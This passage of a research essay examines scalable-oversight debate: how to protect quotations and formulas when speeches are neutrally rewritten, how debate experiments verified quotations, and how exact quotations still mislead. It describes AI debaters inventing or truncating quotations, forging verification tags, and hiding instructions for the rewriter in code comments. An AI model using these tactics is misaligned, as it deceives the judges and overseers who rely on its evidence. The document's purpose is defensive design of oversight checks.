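Programs that mask formulas during translation are a closer match, because the model changes every sentence around the formulas. *Machine Translation of Mathematical Text* (Ohri and Schmah, 2020) describes an early one, the PolyMath Translator, which was built to translate mathematical papers from English into French. It replaces each formula with a token, producing sentences such as "Let MATH1X have mean MATH2X and variance MATH3X", then translates the text and puts the formulas back. Without the tokens, it would have to translate fragments such as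 "have mean" on their own. When Google Translate was given the raw LaTeX, it translated `\in`, the command for the set membership symbol, as "dans", and the document no longer compiled.

On 160 sentences from lecture notes, PolyMath scored 53.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while Google Translate scored 46.5. This is weak evidence for masking because the test sentences already had tokens in place of their formulas, so Google Translate benefited from masking too. The difference comes from PolyMath's other features, mainly a model trained partly on mathematical text.

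Hoy and colleagues wrote 12 short, deliberately difficult pieces of German LaTeX and had models translate them into English. A small translation model got two fully right without masking and nine right inside LaTeXMT, which masks formulas and handles formatting separately. GPT-4o, without masking, also got nine right. Masking can evidently make up for a weak model, but it may help a strong model less on short texts.

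LaTeXTrans has the largest test of the three, with 100 papers in computer science, physics and mathematics. The translated files compiled without manual repair in 97% of cases for Chinese, 90% for Korean and 85% for Japanese. People also inspected the layout of 67 Chinese translations and found 59 perfect, compared with 49 of 69 from a rival program. Mathematics was the hardest subject, with severe damage in three of 20 papers. These rates are encouraging because whole papers contain many more formulas than a debate speech. But the compilation test would not detect a formula in the wrong sentence, since the file can still compile.

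Even a small chance of losing each token adds up over a long speech. If each token survives with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tokens survive with probability pᵏ. For p = 0.99 and k = 20:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one speech in five would fail the check. The invented speech, with seven tokens, would pass about 93% of the time. At TransLaTeX's unchecked rate of 0.92, a speech with 20 tokens would pass only 19% of the time. For 99% of such speeches to pass on the first attempt, the rewriter would have to keep 99.95% of the tokens.

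The losses are unlikely to be independent. A rewriter that leaves out a sentence loses all the tokens in it, so the losses are concentrated in fewer speeches and more speeches pass than the formula predicts. This clustering also makes retries less effective, because a speech that fails once may well fail again. If failures were independent, a second attempt would raise the 82% to about 97%, and a third to more than 99%.

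Graehl's results show both patterns. A translation model processed 69,480 texts with numbered placeholders for names and other personal details, and 98.31% passed the automatic checks. A second model retried the 1,171 failures and succeeded on 86% of them, leaving 164 texts (0.24%) that the program rejected. If the failures had been random, a second model as reliable as the first would have succeeded on about 98%. Either some texts were hard for both models, or the second model was weaker. Retrying is still worthwhile, since it removed most of the failures.

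Survival rates also vary widely between systems. *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation* (2026) examines a type of model that sets its output length before filling in the text. From English into Chinese, the model kept 66.9% of placeholders under one method of choosing the length and 89.1% under another that allowed more room. From Chinese into English, it kept 96.6% even with the first method. A house style that pressed the rewriter to be brief might cause similar losses. Hoy and colleagues saw an even larger difference between two programs that used the same model to translate Italian into Ladin, an Alpine minority language. Their own program got nine of 12 pieces right. An older tool, also called TransLaTeX but unrelated to Lyn and Graham's system, left its tokens in the output, and only one piece compiled. Anyone setting up a neutral rewriter should therefore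 measure survival with the model, prompt and token format they plan to use.

### Writing around a gap

The main drawback of masking is that the rewriter has to write sentences without knowing what will go into them. Hoy and colleagues give a German example that means "Check whether A = B". In German, the sentence ends with the verb "ist" ("is"), after the formula. With the formula masked, the model treated the token as a noun and produced "Check whether #1_ is". Restoring the formula intact gave the ungrammatical English sentence "Check whether A = B is".

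Restyling within English avoids that problem but has others. The rewriter has to choose between "a" and "an" before {FIGURE-3} without seeing the number, and 60% takes "a" while 80% takes "an". Similarly, "The manual states {QUOTE-4}" is grammatical if the quotation is a full sentence, but not if it is a fragment such as "slow on unsorted input".

Errors of meaning are worse than errors of grammar. From "The new index answered in {FIGURE-1} against {FIGURE-2}", the rewriter can't tell which index was faster. If it wrongly guesses that "the new index was slower", every token will still pass the check, but the sentence will contradict its figures. Graehl notes a similar limit. In one test, a valid marker for a county contained the name of a city, and the structural check could not detect the mistake.

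Hiding formulas doesn't always make the surrounding prose worse. In LaTeXTrans, the step that splits up the document and inserts placeholders raised an automatic estimate of translation quality from about 67 to 74 for both models tested. Some of that gain may come from giving the model shorter pieces, but it suggests that LaTeX commands harm the translation more than missing formulas do. The case for hiding a plain "60%" is much weaker, because a figure like that doesn't cause this problem.

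Losing a passage matters more when the surrounding prose depends on it. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that removing sensitive details from a request often breaks its coherence. Debate speeches depend heavily on their figures and quotations, because these are usually what the sentences are about.

### Letting the rewriter know more

A privacy tool has to hide names from the model. A neutral rewriter is trusted and nothing in the speech is secret, so passages are hidden only to stop the rewriter from changing them. The program can therefore give the rewriter more information than a privacy tool could, as long as the passages stay unchanged.

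The smallest step is to put the type of passage in the token, as in {QUOTE-4}. Ohri and Schmah suggest labelling formulas by their grammatical role, to show the model whether a token stands for a noun or a whole clause. That might have prevented "Check whether A = B is". A label can also carry a short description. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) lists a method that replaces a street address with a phrase such as "a residential address in a major city", and a debate token could likewise read {FIGURE-1: time in seconds, new index}. But someone has to write these descriptions, and a debater who wrote its own could slip in persuasive wording. The program should match tokens by number alone, since models sometimes alter the label. Graehl's translation model turned some labels into Turkish, but the numbers still identified the passages.

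*SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces each private detail with a realistic substitute of the same type, and reports more useful answers than with placeholders. This method is a poor fit for debate. If the program replaced 0.84 s with an invented 0.40 s, the rewriter might describe the new index as five times as fast, and that claim would remain after the program restored the real figure. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* found the same kind of problem in factual tasks, where invented details often acted as false premises.

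A better option for a capable model is to leave the passage visible but locked. The program puts numbered marks around the passage, the rewriter reads and copies it, and the program then replaces the text between the marks with the stored original. The rewriter can fit its grammar and comparisons to the real figures, and the program corrects any copying errors inside the marks. However, the rewriter still has to keep the marks intact, and this method uses more of them. In a small pilot by Graehl, one translation model kept simple placeholders in all nine test sentences. When each placeholder had a bracketed value beside it, the same model broke the format in all five sentences that contained one. A second model, which could follow written instructions, kept the format in all five. Both models were fairly small, at 12 billion parameters.

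Masking protected passages also keeps the rewriter from responding to them. If they were visible, it could copy a loaded word from a quotation into the nearby prose, or follow an instruction that a debater had hidden in a code comment.

Another approach changes how the model generates text so that it copies more accurately. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that models mainly err by replacing part of a passage with something plausible or by continuing past its end. The paper's add-on, CopyGen, detects when the output has begun to follow the source, proposes a stretch to copy, and accepts it up to the first doubtful word or symbol. It raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms across three small open models. CopyGen needs the model's internal scores, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide. It also reduces errors without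 eliminating them, whereas a stored original is always exact.

The rewriter could also be limited to the prose between the passages. The seven protected passages in the invented speech leave eight stretches of ordinary text. The rewriter reads the whole speech but returns only replacements for those eight stretches, and the program joins them to the protected passages. For example, the rewriter would replace " against " with ", compared with ". It never outputs a protected passage, so it can't drop, alter or repeat one. It can't change their order either, so the sentence about Rao's proof would have to keep the formula first: "Cost grows as T(n) = c n log n, as Rao (2024) proved." Keeping the order matters little in a short speech, but it could make long sentences awkward. The rewriter could still attach a figure to the wrong claim, so this method also needs a check for meaning.

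A debater could quote a source by giving a pointer, such as "manual, sentence 212", instead of copying the text, and the program would fetch the words. This prevents misquotation, although the debater can still point to an irrelevant sentence. According to *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025), sentence numbers work well when the selection consists of complete sentences but not when it can start and stop anywhere. For those cases, the paper's method has the model copy the words, then uses approximate matching to find the passage they came from. The program can then show the judge the source's wording instead of the model's copy. Pointers work only if the program has the source document, so they suit quotations from a shared text much better than a debater's own calculations.

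## How reading-comprehension debates check quotations

Most of the evidence on quotations in debate comes from experiments in which a program could search the source. In five experiments in 2023 and 2024, debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't read, and a program verified their quotations. In one experiment, the judge did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The checks suited fiction, but the best-documented one ignores punctuation and capital letters, so it would accept "15 mg" as a quotation from a source that has "1.5 mg".

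### A story that the judge can't read

All five experiments used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words. Most drew on its science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works, because judges were unlikely to know them. They also mostly used hard questions, which readers with unlimited time answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds got wrong. One debater defends the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge sees the question, the two answers and what the debaters write.

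Hiding the story from the judge imitates a future in which AI systems know much more than the people supervising them. It also makes quotations essential. As Khan, Hughes and colleagues point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), without them a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

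### Five experiments and their quotation rules

Michael and colleagues set the tightest limits. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotations. The judge's screen highlighted certified quotations in yellow and listed them in a side panel in story order. The transcripts record where each quotation starts and ends in the story. Under these rules, debates between humans revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, and the judges still reached the 84% accuracy mentioned earlier.

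The limit could keep a judge from seeing a full passage. In one debate, about why a Russian spy had sold weapons to two Cubans, the judge asked twice for a whole stretch of dialogue. The debater replied that it was too long and quoted as much as would fit, ending with the fragments "two-twenty" and "grain".

GPT-4 stayed well below the limit. In each round, a pair of human debaters quoted 362 new characters out of 1,319 (27%), while a pair of GPT-4 debaters quoted 127 out of 1,188 (11%). More than a third of GPT-4's quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the humans. GPT-4 also had to copy its quotations word for word between tags, and was told in its prompt that any change would disqualify it.

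Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, replaced the threat with an automatic check. Debaters put their quotations between tags, and a program searched the passage for each one with a fairly strict pattern and labelled it verified or unverified. Quotations with harmless copying errors were labelled unverified, as were invented ones. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations and to distrust anything in ordinary quotation marks.

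Debaters could quote as much as they wanted. Radhakrishnan planned to add a penalty if they began quoting much more, or tried to quote the whole text, but the amount stayed roughly constant during training. The debaters and the judge, all versions of Claude 2, were trained together. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no debate stayed at about 67%.

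Khan and colleagues describe their matching rule in more detail:

1. The program takes the text between a debater's quotation tags.
2. It converts this text and the story to lowercase and strips the punctuation from both.
3. It searches the story for the quotation.
4. It labels the quotation verified if the search succeeds and unverified if it fails.

Text outside the tags goes through unchecked. An argument could have at most 150 words, quotations included.

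Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the method to Wikipedia articles and to experts' explanations of science questions. When the tag was called "quote", models often marked lines of dialogue instead of supporting evidence, and marked nothing in articles without characters. Renaming the tag "passage" avoided the problem. What a debater marks as a quotation can therefore depend on a single word in its prompt, which is another reason to run a separate detector.

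The last of the five, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the QuALITY stories again and trained a small Llama 3 model to debate. Its published transcripts show verified quotations in red.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | Humans | 84% | 74% |
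| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Humans | 78% | 80% |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, trained | Claude 2, trained | 78% | Not reported |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Humans | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | 77% | 68% |

The rows differ in their questions, judges and debaters, so results are mainly comparable within a row. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate did better than consultancy on the tasks they tested. Consultants could use certified quotations too, so the quotation check can't explain debate's advantage. Measuring the effect of the quotations themselves requires a different comparison.

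### What the quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The debaters could only quote the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third, as in the main experiment. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy.

As expected, judges did badly without quotations, since debaters could then say anything about the story. More surprisingly, judges were less accurate with both arguments and quotations than with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues conclude that free prose of any kind helps the side with the wrong answer. They kept the arguments in their main experiment because human judges find them more natural to read.

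This supports leaving quotations unchanged and rewriting only the prose around them. How much a neutral rewrite would help the judge depends on why the arguments did harm. Plain wording should help if the wrong side won votes by sounding confident, but not if it won them with false claims about what the quotations meant, because a faithful rewrite would preserve those claims. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. It also doesn't separate the value of quoting from the value of checking, because the version without quotations removed both. Separating those would require a test with quotations but no labels.

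Kenton and colleagues see the result as a weakness of the test. They think it shows that the quotation check contributes more to the judge's accuracy than the arguments do, and they doubt that people supervising much stronger systems will have such a tool. Their objection is fair for questions whose answers aren't in any document, but weaker for formulas and programs, which a computer can often check in other ways.

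Arnesen and colleagues found some support for the view that evidence matters more than rebuttal. When the judge was shown speeches that each side had written without seeing the other's, accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for real debates. Similarly, 13 of the 16 human judges who replied to a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations.

Debaters adapt to judges like these. The stronger debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment used more verified quotations and preferred longer ones, while the weaker debaters invented more quotations. This may be partly because of how the researchers strengthened the debaters. For each turn, a model generated up to 32 candidate arguments, and the program labelled their quotations. A second model then chose the most persuasive candidate. It couldn't see the story, but it could use the labels to favour accurate quotations.

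Training can also make debaters quote more. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters used 96% more quoted words after training, although Radhakrishnan's debaters quoted about as much as before. If a system protects quotations from rewriting, an increase that large would leave the rewriter much less text to neutralise. A limit like the 250 characters that Michael and colleagues allowed therefore seems wise, even if debaters show no sign of abusing quotation at first.

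Labelling a quotation as unverified doesn't fully protect the judge. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to, and they revised the judge's prompt several times to reduce the problem. Newer judges may follow the instruction better, but if text fails the check, it is still safer not to present it to the judge as a quotation.

### Tasks without a source text

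Kenton and colleagues also ran debates on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where there was no hidden article to quote. For these tasks they removed the passage tags and the check without replacing them. They told debaters on article tasks that verified passages were crucial, and debaters on the other tasks that clear claims were crucial. One judge's prompt still contained a reminder not to trust unverified quotations, although the program no longer verified any.

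Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On text tasks without an article, the advantage was small or absent. The quotation check may not explain this difference, because without an article, the judge already had everything the debaters had and so had less to gain from them.

The judge's mistakes suggest that other kinds of check would have been useful. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A program that checked each step of the proof could have settled many of these disputes. In the mathematics task, the two answers were short Python programs. Running them would have shown the judge each program's output, but not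 which one was based on a correct reading of the question.

Michael and colleagues suggest that debates about code will need an interpreter, a program that runs the code. Khan and colleagues mention using simulators in debates about mathematics and experimental data in debates about physics. They also warn that a strong model may rely on knowledge it can't easily cite, which no quotation check could verify.

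Later experiments have turned to questions of this sort. Elasky and Nakasako tested debates on programming problems, whose solutions they could check by running tests, and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) also covers code and logic. In the pairings of models where debate helped, it beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on a measure of how well the judge labelled answers as right or wrong. The outcome depended partly on whether the judge responded to a criticism by checking the answer or simply deferred to the critic, and the more capable models tended to check.

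A judge checking a criticism needs the exact line of code or equation. If a neutral rewriter has changed it, the judge will be checking something else. These newer debates therefore need protected passages more than debates about stories did, and a matching rule designed for stories won't be enough.

### The matching rule on technical text

Khan and colleagues ignored punctuation when checking quotations, for the good reason that a model copying a sentence may drop a comma or use a different kind of quotation mark, and neither error matters much in a story. Punctuation matters much more in technical writing, where it includes decimal points, minus signs and most of the operators in a program.

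The effect depends on which characters the program deletes. A common method in Python deletes a standard list of 32 characters, which includes the full stop, the hyphen, brackets, and the percent, plus, equals and inequality signs. The open-source library llmp has a function that works this way. The table shows what this method does to some invented examples after conversion to lowercase.

| Source | Quotation | Both become |
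|---|---|---|
| a dose of 1.5 mg | a dose of 15 mg | a dose of 15 mg |
| a change of -3% | a change of 3% | a change of 3 |
| 10^3 rows | 103 rows | 103 rows |
| a 5 MW source | a 5 mW source | a 5 mw source |
| `if n < 10` | `if n > 10` | if n 10 |
| `rows[-1]` | `rows[1]` | rows1 |

Every quotation in the table is wrong but would still get the "verified" label. In the fourth row, megawatts have become milliwatts, a difference of nine orders of magnitude. In the last row, Python would return the second item in a list instead of the last one. The llmp function also removes the words "a", "an" and "the", so it would delete a variable named `a`.

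The rule can also reject a correct quotation. Typeset documents often use a true minus sign, which isn't one of the 32 characters the program deletes. If the source has "a change of −3%" with that sign and the debater types a hyphen instead, the program deletes only the hyphen, and the search fails.

Even if the program kept all punctuation, a simple search would still accept a quotation that appears only inside a longer word or number. The invented benchmark gave a time of 0.84 s for the new index. A debater who quoted it as "84 s" would pass, because "0.84 s" contains those characters. Similarly, "5%" would pass if the source contained "15%".

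Ignoring capitals and punctuation also lets debaters change a quotation's style. Suppose a debater quotes the manual as 'THE OLD INDEX IS SLOW ON UNSORTED INPUT!!!'. The words match, so the program would label the quotation verified, and the judge would see the capitals and exclamation marks that a neutral rewriter is supposed to remove. The program can prevent this by showing the judge the exact text from the source instead of the debater's copy.

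Stricter matching can reject quotations that keep the source's meaning. On the code page for Khan and colleagues' project, a user called tqzhong (2024) asked whether the check would penalise quotations that differed slightly from the story but kept its meaning. One of the project's collaborators replied that it sometimes did, and that this affected the final judgement. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a debater quoted an article on anatomy as "The common bile duct... is formed by the union of" two other ducts. The dots marked an omission in the usual way, but the quotation failed because the article doesn't contain them.

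In the story debates, failed quotation checks rarely changed the result for human judges. Khan and colleagues examined the causes of all 161 wrong verdicts by their human judges. Unverified quotations from the side with the correct answer contributed to 3% of the errors in consultancies and to none in debates. Technical passages would probably fail the check more often, because formulas and numbers can be written in many equivalent forms.

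A strict rule with a chance to retry is better than a lenient one, because wrongly accepting a quotation is more serious than wrongly rejecting it. After a wrongful rejection, the debater can correct the quotation and try again before the judge reads anything. But if the program accepts a false quotation, the judge receives it marked as verified, and only an alert opponent can correct the error.

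### A rule for each kind of content

One compromise is to ignore typography but keep punctuation. *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model*, a guide from the software company Vaquill, ignores differences between curly and straight quotation marks, between kinds of dash and between kinds of space, and converts all text to lowercase. It says these changes remove only typography, not meaning.

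That is nearly true of ordinary prose, but not of technical text. Vaquill's method first applies NFKC, a standard conversion that replaces special forms of a character with plain ones. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so 10² becomes 102. Even without that step, converting to lowercase would make megawatts (MW) indistinguishable from milliwatts (mW). No single rule can be lenient enough for prose and strict enough for formulas, so the program should choose a rule for each kind of passage.

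| Passage | Differences the program can ignore | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation in prose | Curly or straight quotation marks, line breaks, repeated spaces | Every word and all other punctuation, starting and ending at whole words |
| Figure | Ordinary or non-breaking space before the unit | The whole number, with its sign, decimal point, digits and unit |
| Formula | Spacing that has no mathematical meaning | Every symbol, its case and its position, including superscripts |
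| Code | The type of line ending | Every other character, including indentation |
| Citation | The citation style | The identity of the work in an agreed list |

A sentence can contain more than one kind of passage. If a debater quotes "the dose rose to 1.5 mg", the program should apply the prose rule to the words and the figure rule to "1.5 mg". It would then accept a curly apostrophe elsewhere in the sentence but reject a missing decimal point.

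The program can split a quotation at each omission the debater has marked, then search for the pieces in order. Both pieces of the bile-duct quotation would pass, since "is formed by the union of" follows "The common bile duct" in the article. But an omission can hide a "not", so the program should require the pieces to be close together and show the opponent the missing words.

Very short quotations are a problem under any rule because they can match by accident. A long manual probably contains the word "slow" many times and the figure "0.84 s" more than once. The program should record which occurrence the debater means, as Michael and colleagues' transcripts do with start and end positions, so that the opponent can read the surrounding text without searching for it.

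These rules show only that a passage matches its source. A debater's own calculation has no source, so the program can stop the rewriter from changing it but can't mark it as verified.

### Verify, lock, rewrite, verify again

None of the five experiments rewrote the arguments, so the labels stayed next to the words the program had checked. If a neutral rewriter reworded a quotation already labelled verified, the label would be false, but the judge would still be under instructions to trust it. This would be worse than an unlabelled misquotation, which the judge would have reason to doubt.

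Checking only after the rewriting would catch the change, but the judge would blame the debater for the rewriter's error. The program therefore has to check before the rewriting and again after it:

1. Remove any verification labels that the debater has typed.
2. Check each quotation against the source under the rule for its kind.
3. Return failed quotations to the debater, with the closest passage in the source.
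4. Lock each quotation that passes, storing the source's own characters and their position.
5. Have the neutral rewriter restate the prose around the locked passages.
6. Compare the quotations in the finished text with the source, and only then add the labels.

The first step prevents forgery. Khan and colleagues' program did not change text outside the quotation tags, so a debater that typed the "verified" tag itself might have passed off an invented quotation as checked evidence, unless another part of the software removed the tag.

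The third step gives honest debaters a way to recover from copying errors. In some of Khan and colleagues' debates, a critic with access to the story similarly told the debater which quotations had failed and suggested better ones. The critic sometimes misquoted the story too, so the program has to check the corrected version as strictly as the first. If a debater runs out of attempts, the rewriter can report the claim without quotation marks: "The debater says that the manual describes the old index as slow." The judge then knows what the debater claims but doesn't mistake it for the manual's wording.

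The program can lock quotations with either the placeholders or the fixed stretches of text described earlier. Either way, the last check should compare the finished text with the source rather than the stored copy. If the program stored the wrong characters in the fourth step, a comparison with that copy would miss the mistake.

Quotations should be checked again after any later edit. When an argument ran over the word limit, Khan and colleagues' program sometimes cut it off in the middle of a quotation, then closed the quotation so that the shortened version could still be checked. Cutting before checking is the right order, but a shortened quotation can pass the check and still mislead. For example, cutting "1.5 mg" after the first digit leaves "1", which a simple search would find in the source. A rule that quoted numbers must match complete numbers in the source would reject it.

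In debates with several rounds, debaters quote each other as well as the source. Suppose the rewrite changes the first debater's "a crushing 60% cut" to "a reduction of 60%". If the second debater attacks the original phrase, the judge won't find it in the first debater's speech, and the second debater will appear to have made it up. Both debaters should therefore receive the rewritten version of each speech before they reply, and the program should check their quotations of each other against that version. This also stops debaters from bringing loaded language back by quoting their opponent's insults, or their own, as protected text.

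The label should be specific. "Verified" could imply that the program had confirmed the debater's claim, when it had only found the quoted words in a document. A label such as "these words appear in the manual, sentence 212" avoids that implication and lets the opponent find the context.

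## How accurate quotations and citations can still mislead

The invented speech about the database index quoted a manual: 'the old index is slow on unsorted input'. The manual's full sentence is this:

> Some users report that the old index is slow on unsorted input, which we could not reproduce.

The quotation passes a strict check because its eight words occur in the source in that order. But the manual's writers looked into the complaint and couldn't confirm it. A match proves only that the words are in the document. In the story debates, judges with a single adviser made mistakes mostly because they hadn't seen some of the evidence. An opponent who knows the source can often supply what is missing. Misleading citations are harder to guard against, because a name can sway a judge who hasn't read any of the work.

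The neutral rewriter changed "The manual itself admits" to the calmer "The manual states", but both versions wrongly attribute the complaint to the manual's writers. A rewriter given only a placeholder for the quotation can't detect this error. "The manual contains the words" would be a safer phrase for the house style because it is true whatever the context.

### Five ways to mislead with exact words

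The debater in the example cut a qualifier from each end of the sentence. A debater can cut a negation in the same way, by quoting "the old index loses data" from "We found no evidence that the old index loses data". Writers mark an omission in the middle of a quotation with dots but usually leave trimmed ends unmarked, so a rule about marked omissions won't catch either case. A rule that debaters must quote whole sentences would catch both, but it would still miss a correction in the next sentence, such as "Version 4 fixed this."

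A debater can also quote a speaker whom the source doesn't endorse. For example, the complaint about the old index comes from "some users". Characters in novels lie, court judgments set out the losing side's case, and scientific papers summarise theories to refute them. Quoting the whole sentence makes this clear only if the sentence names the speaker, and in a long dialogue the name may be a page away.

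Quoting two distant sentences together can create a claim that appears nowhere in the source. Suppose sentence 90 of the manual is "After a crash, the old index rebuilds itself" and sentence 300, about backing up the whole disk, is "This can take several hours." Together they suggest that the index takes hours to rebuild. Both quotations are exact, but "this" now seems to refer to the rebuild instead of the backup. Listing the quotations in story order, as Michael and colleagues did, makes such joins a little easier to notice, and adding sentence numbers would help further.

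A debater can mislead by quoting only the evidence for one side, without cutting or joining quotations. If the manual reports five benchmarks and the old index won four, a debater arguing against the old index can quote the fifth result in full, with its context, and still mislead the judge, because the other four may be in another chapter.

Finally, a debater can choose a quotation for its emotive wording. The house style stops a debater from writing "savage", but a trade union leader's "savage pay cuts" has to reach the judge unchanged. The word is evidence if the question is how the union reacted, but if the question is how much members would lose, the £8,000 in the same sentence is enough, and the program could ask the debater to quote only that. Emotive wording is probably the least harmful of the five. When Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts in their debates between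 humans, they blamed rhetoric and style for only 8%, although they didn't separate the debaters' own rhetoric from rhetoric in the quotations.

### True sentences chosen to persuade

The clearest measurement of selection comes from an experiment in which the persuaders could only quote. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built agents that pick sentences from a passage to convince a question-answering model of an assigned answer. The passages and questions came from English reading exams for Chinese students, with four options per question. People then saw the question, the options and one sentence chosen by an agent, but not the passage.

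| What people saw | Chose the agent's answer when it was wrong | Chose the agent's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 15.8% | 52.5% |
| One sentence chosen by the best agent | 31.1% | 74.6% |
| One sentence chosen by a person | 30.4% | 75.1% |

One accurate sentence roughly doubled the share of people who chose a wrong answer. In a debate, everything these people read would have counted as verified quotation, so a neutral rewriter would have had nothing to change.

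A second set of exams used conversations. In one, two people discuss how life might change over the next 50 years, and the test-taker has to identify their topic. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future (the correct answer). For each option, including the two wrong ones, an agent found a line that made the judge model more than 99% confident in it. That model dates from 2019, and a current one would probably be more cautious about a single line. But human readers were swayed as well, and that finding does not depend on the model's age.

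Competition between selectors undid much of the damage. When the agents for all four answers contributed sentences, people read an average of 3.3 sentences out of 18.2. With the best agents, they answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.5% with no passage. This was still about nine points below the 82.3% scored with the full passage. People scored 73.5% with sentences picked by someone who had no answer to defend, so the rival selections were about as informative as a neutral one.

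In the story debates, the persuaders could write prose as well as use quotations. Michael et al. and Khan et al. each read the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer, and noted the causes. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate |
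|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of an adviser on the wrong side | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Side with the correct answer used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Side with the correct answer didn't respond properly to its opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Judge overlooked an argument or evidence in the transcript | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |

Michael and colleagues' columns cover human advisers and debaters and rest on only about 25 wrong verdicts each, while Khan and colleagues' 161 wrong verdicts came from sessions with GPT-4-Turbo. Both teams found that missing evidence was the main problem in consultancy. The wrong-side advisers in the later experiment quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they often got none, and they could not tell whether an adviser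 was honest and had none to show or was dishonest and hiding it.

The percentages describe only the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. Across all sessions in the later experiment, hidden evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about one in six consultancies (74% of the 22% that went wrong), and the correct side's poor use of evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about one in twelve debates (67% of the 12% that went wrong).

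Showing the judge more of the source didn't solve the problem. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim is more credible when an informed opponent could have refuted it but didn't, while a consultant has to rely on more quotations. The gap widened as Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive models, because model judges became less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate.

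### When the opponent can supply the missing context

The obvious objection to these worries is that an opponent can expose a misleading quotation. In the invented case, the opponent can reply that the manual's sentence ends with 'which we could not reproduce'. This brief reply settles the point and damages the first debater's credibility, so a debater who expects it has less reason to cut the sentence short.

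The objection is largely right, but it depends on the opponent finding the missing passage. In the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the debater on the correct side often failed to use a line from the story that clearly proved its answer or refuted the other side, and sometimes repeated an old quotation instead. Those debaters were models from 2023. Current models should be better at searching a text, but also at choosing misleading passages, so the net effect is hard to predict.

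The opponent also needs a turn to reply. Khan and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in each of three rounds, so neither could answer a misleading quotation from the last round. In the experiment with human debaters, the judge decided when to stop. In 25% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, and in another 8% the judge had just switched sides and stopped before anyone could respond. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait for at least one more round in both situations. If the number of rounds is fixed, banning new quotations in the last round would have a similar effect, as long as the ban exempted quotations that only add context to earlier ones.

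Some replies can't be supported with a quotation. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. For example, an opponent can't quote a passage to show that the manual never recommends replacing the old index. At the opponent's request, the program could search the manual for "replace" and show the judge every result.

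It could also show the surrounding text automatically. It already has the location of each quotation in its source, so it can display the whole sentence with the quoted words highlighted, and the sentences before and after in a lighter colour. In the example, showing the whole sentence lengthens the passage from 39 characters to 93 and removes the deception. The opponent can then use its limited words for something else.

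Automatically showing the text around each quotation works well when a debater has cut a qualifier, and fairly well when the quoted words come from a speaker whom the source doesn't endorse. It helps somewhat when a debater has joined separate lines, because the judge can see that "This can take several hours" follows a sentence about disk backups. It doesn't reveal four favourable benchmarks in another chapter, so the judge still needs the opponent to point those out. It also gives the judge more to read, and a debater could quote a dull sentence because the next one is inflammatory. Showing the same fixed amount of surrounding text for both sides limits this tactic but doesn't prevent it.

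The experiment with human debaters doesn't show how much it would help to display the sentences around each quotation automatically, because its judges saw only what the debaters chose to reveal. To find out, researchers could use the recorded positions of the quotations to add those sentences to the same debates, then give the debates to new judges and compare the verdicts. This would be much cheaper than running new debates.

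### A citation needs three checks

A citation such as "As Rao (2024) proved" points the judge to a possible source of support without quoting it. The work may not exist, it may not contain the claim, or it may contain the claim but deserve little weight.

A program can check whether a cited work exists by looking up its author, title and year in a database. This catches invented references and is easy enough to do for every citation. But it can't catch a real reference attached to the wrong claim, which is common even among scientists who aren't debating anyone.

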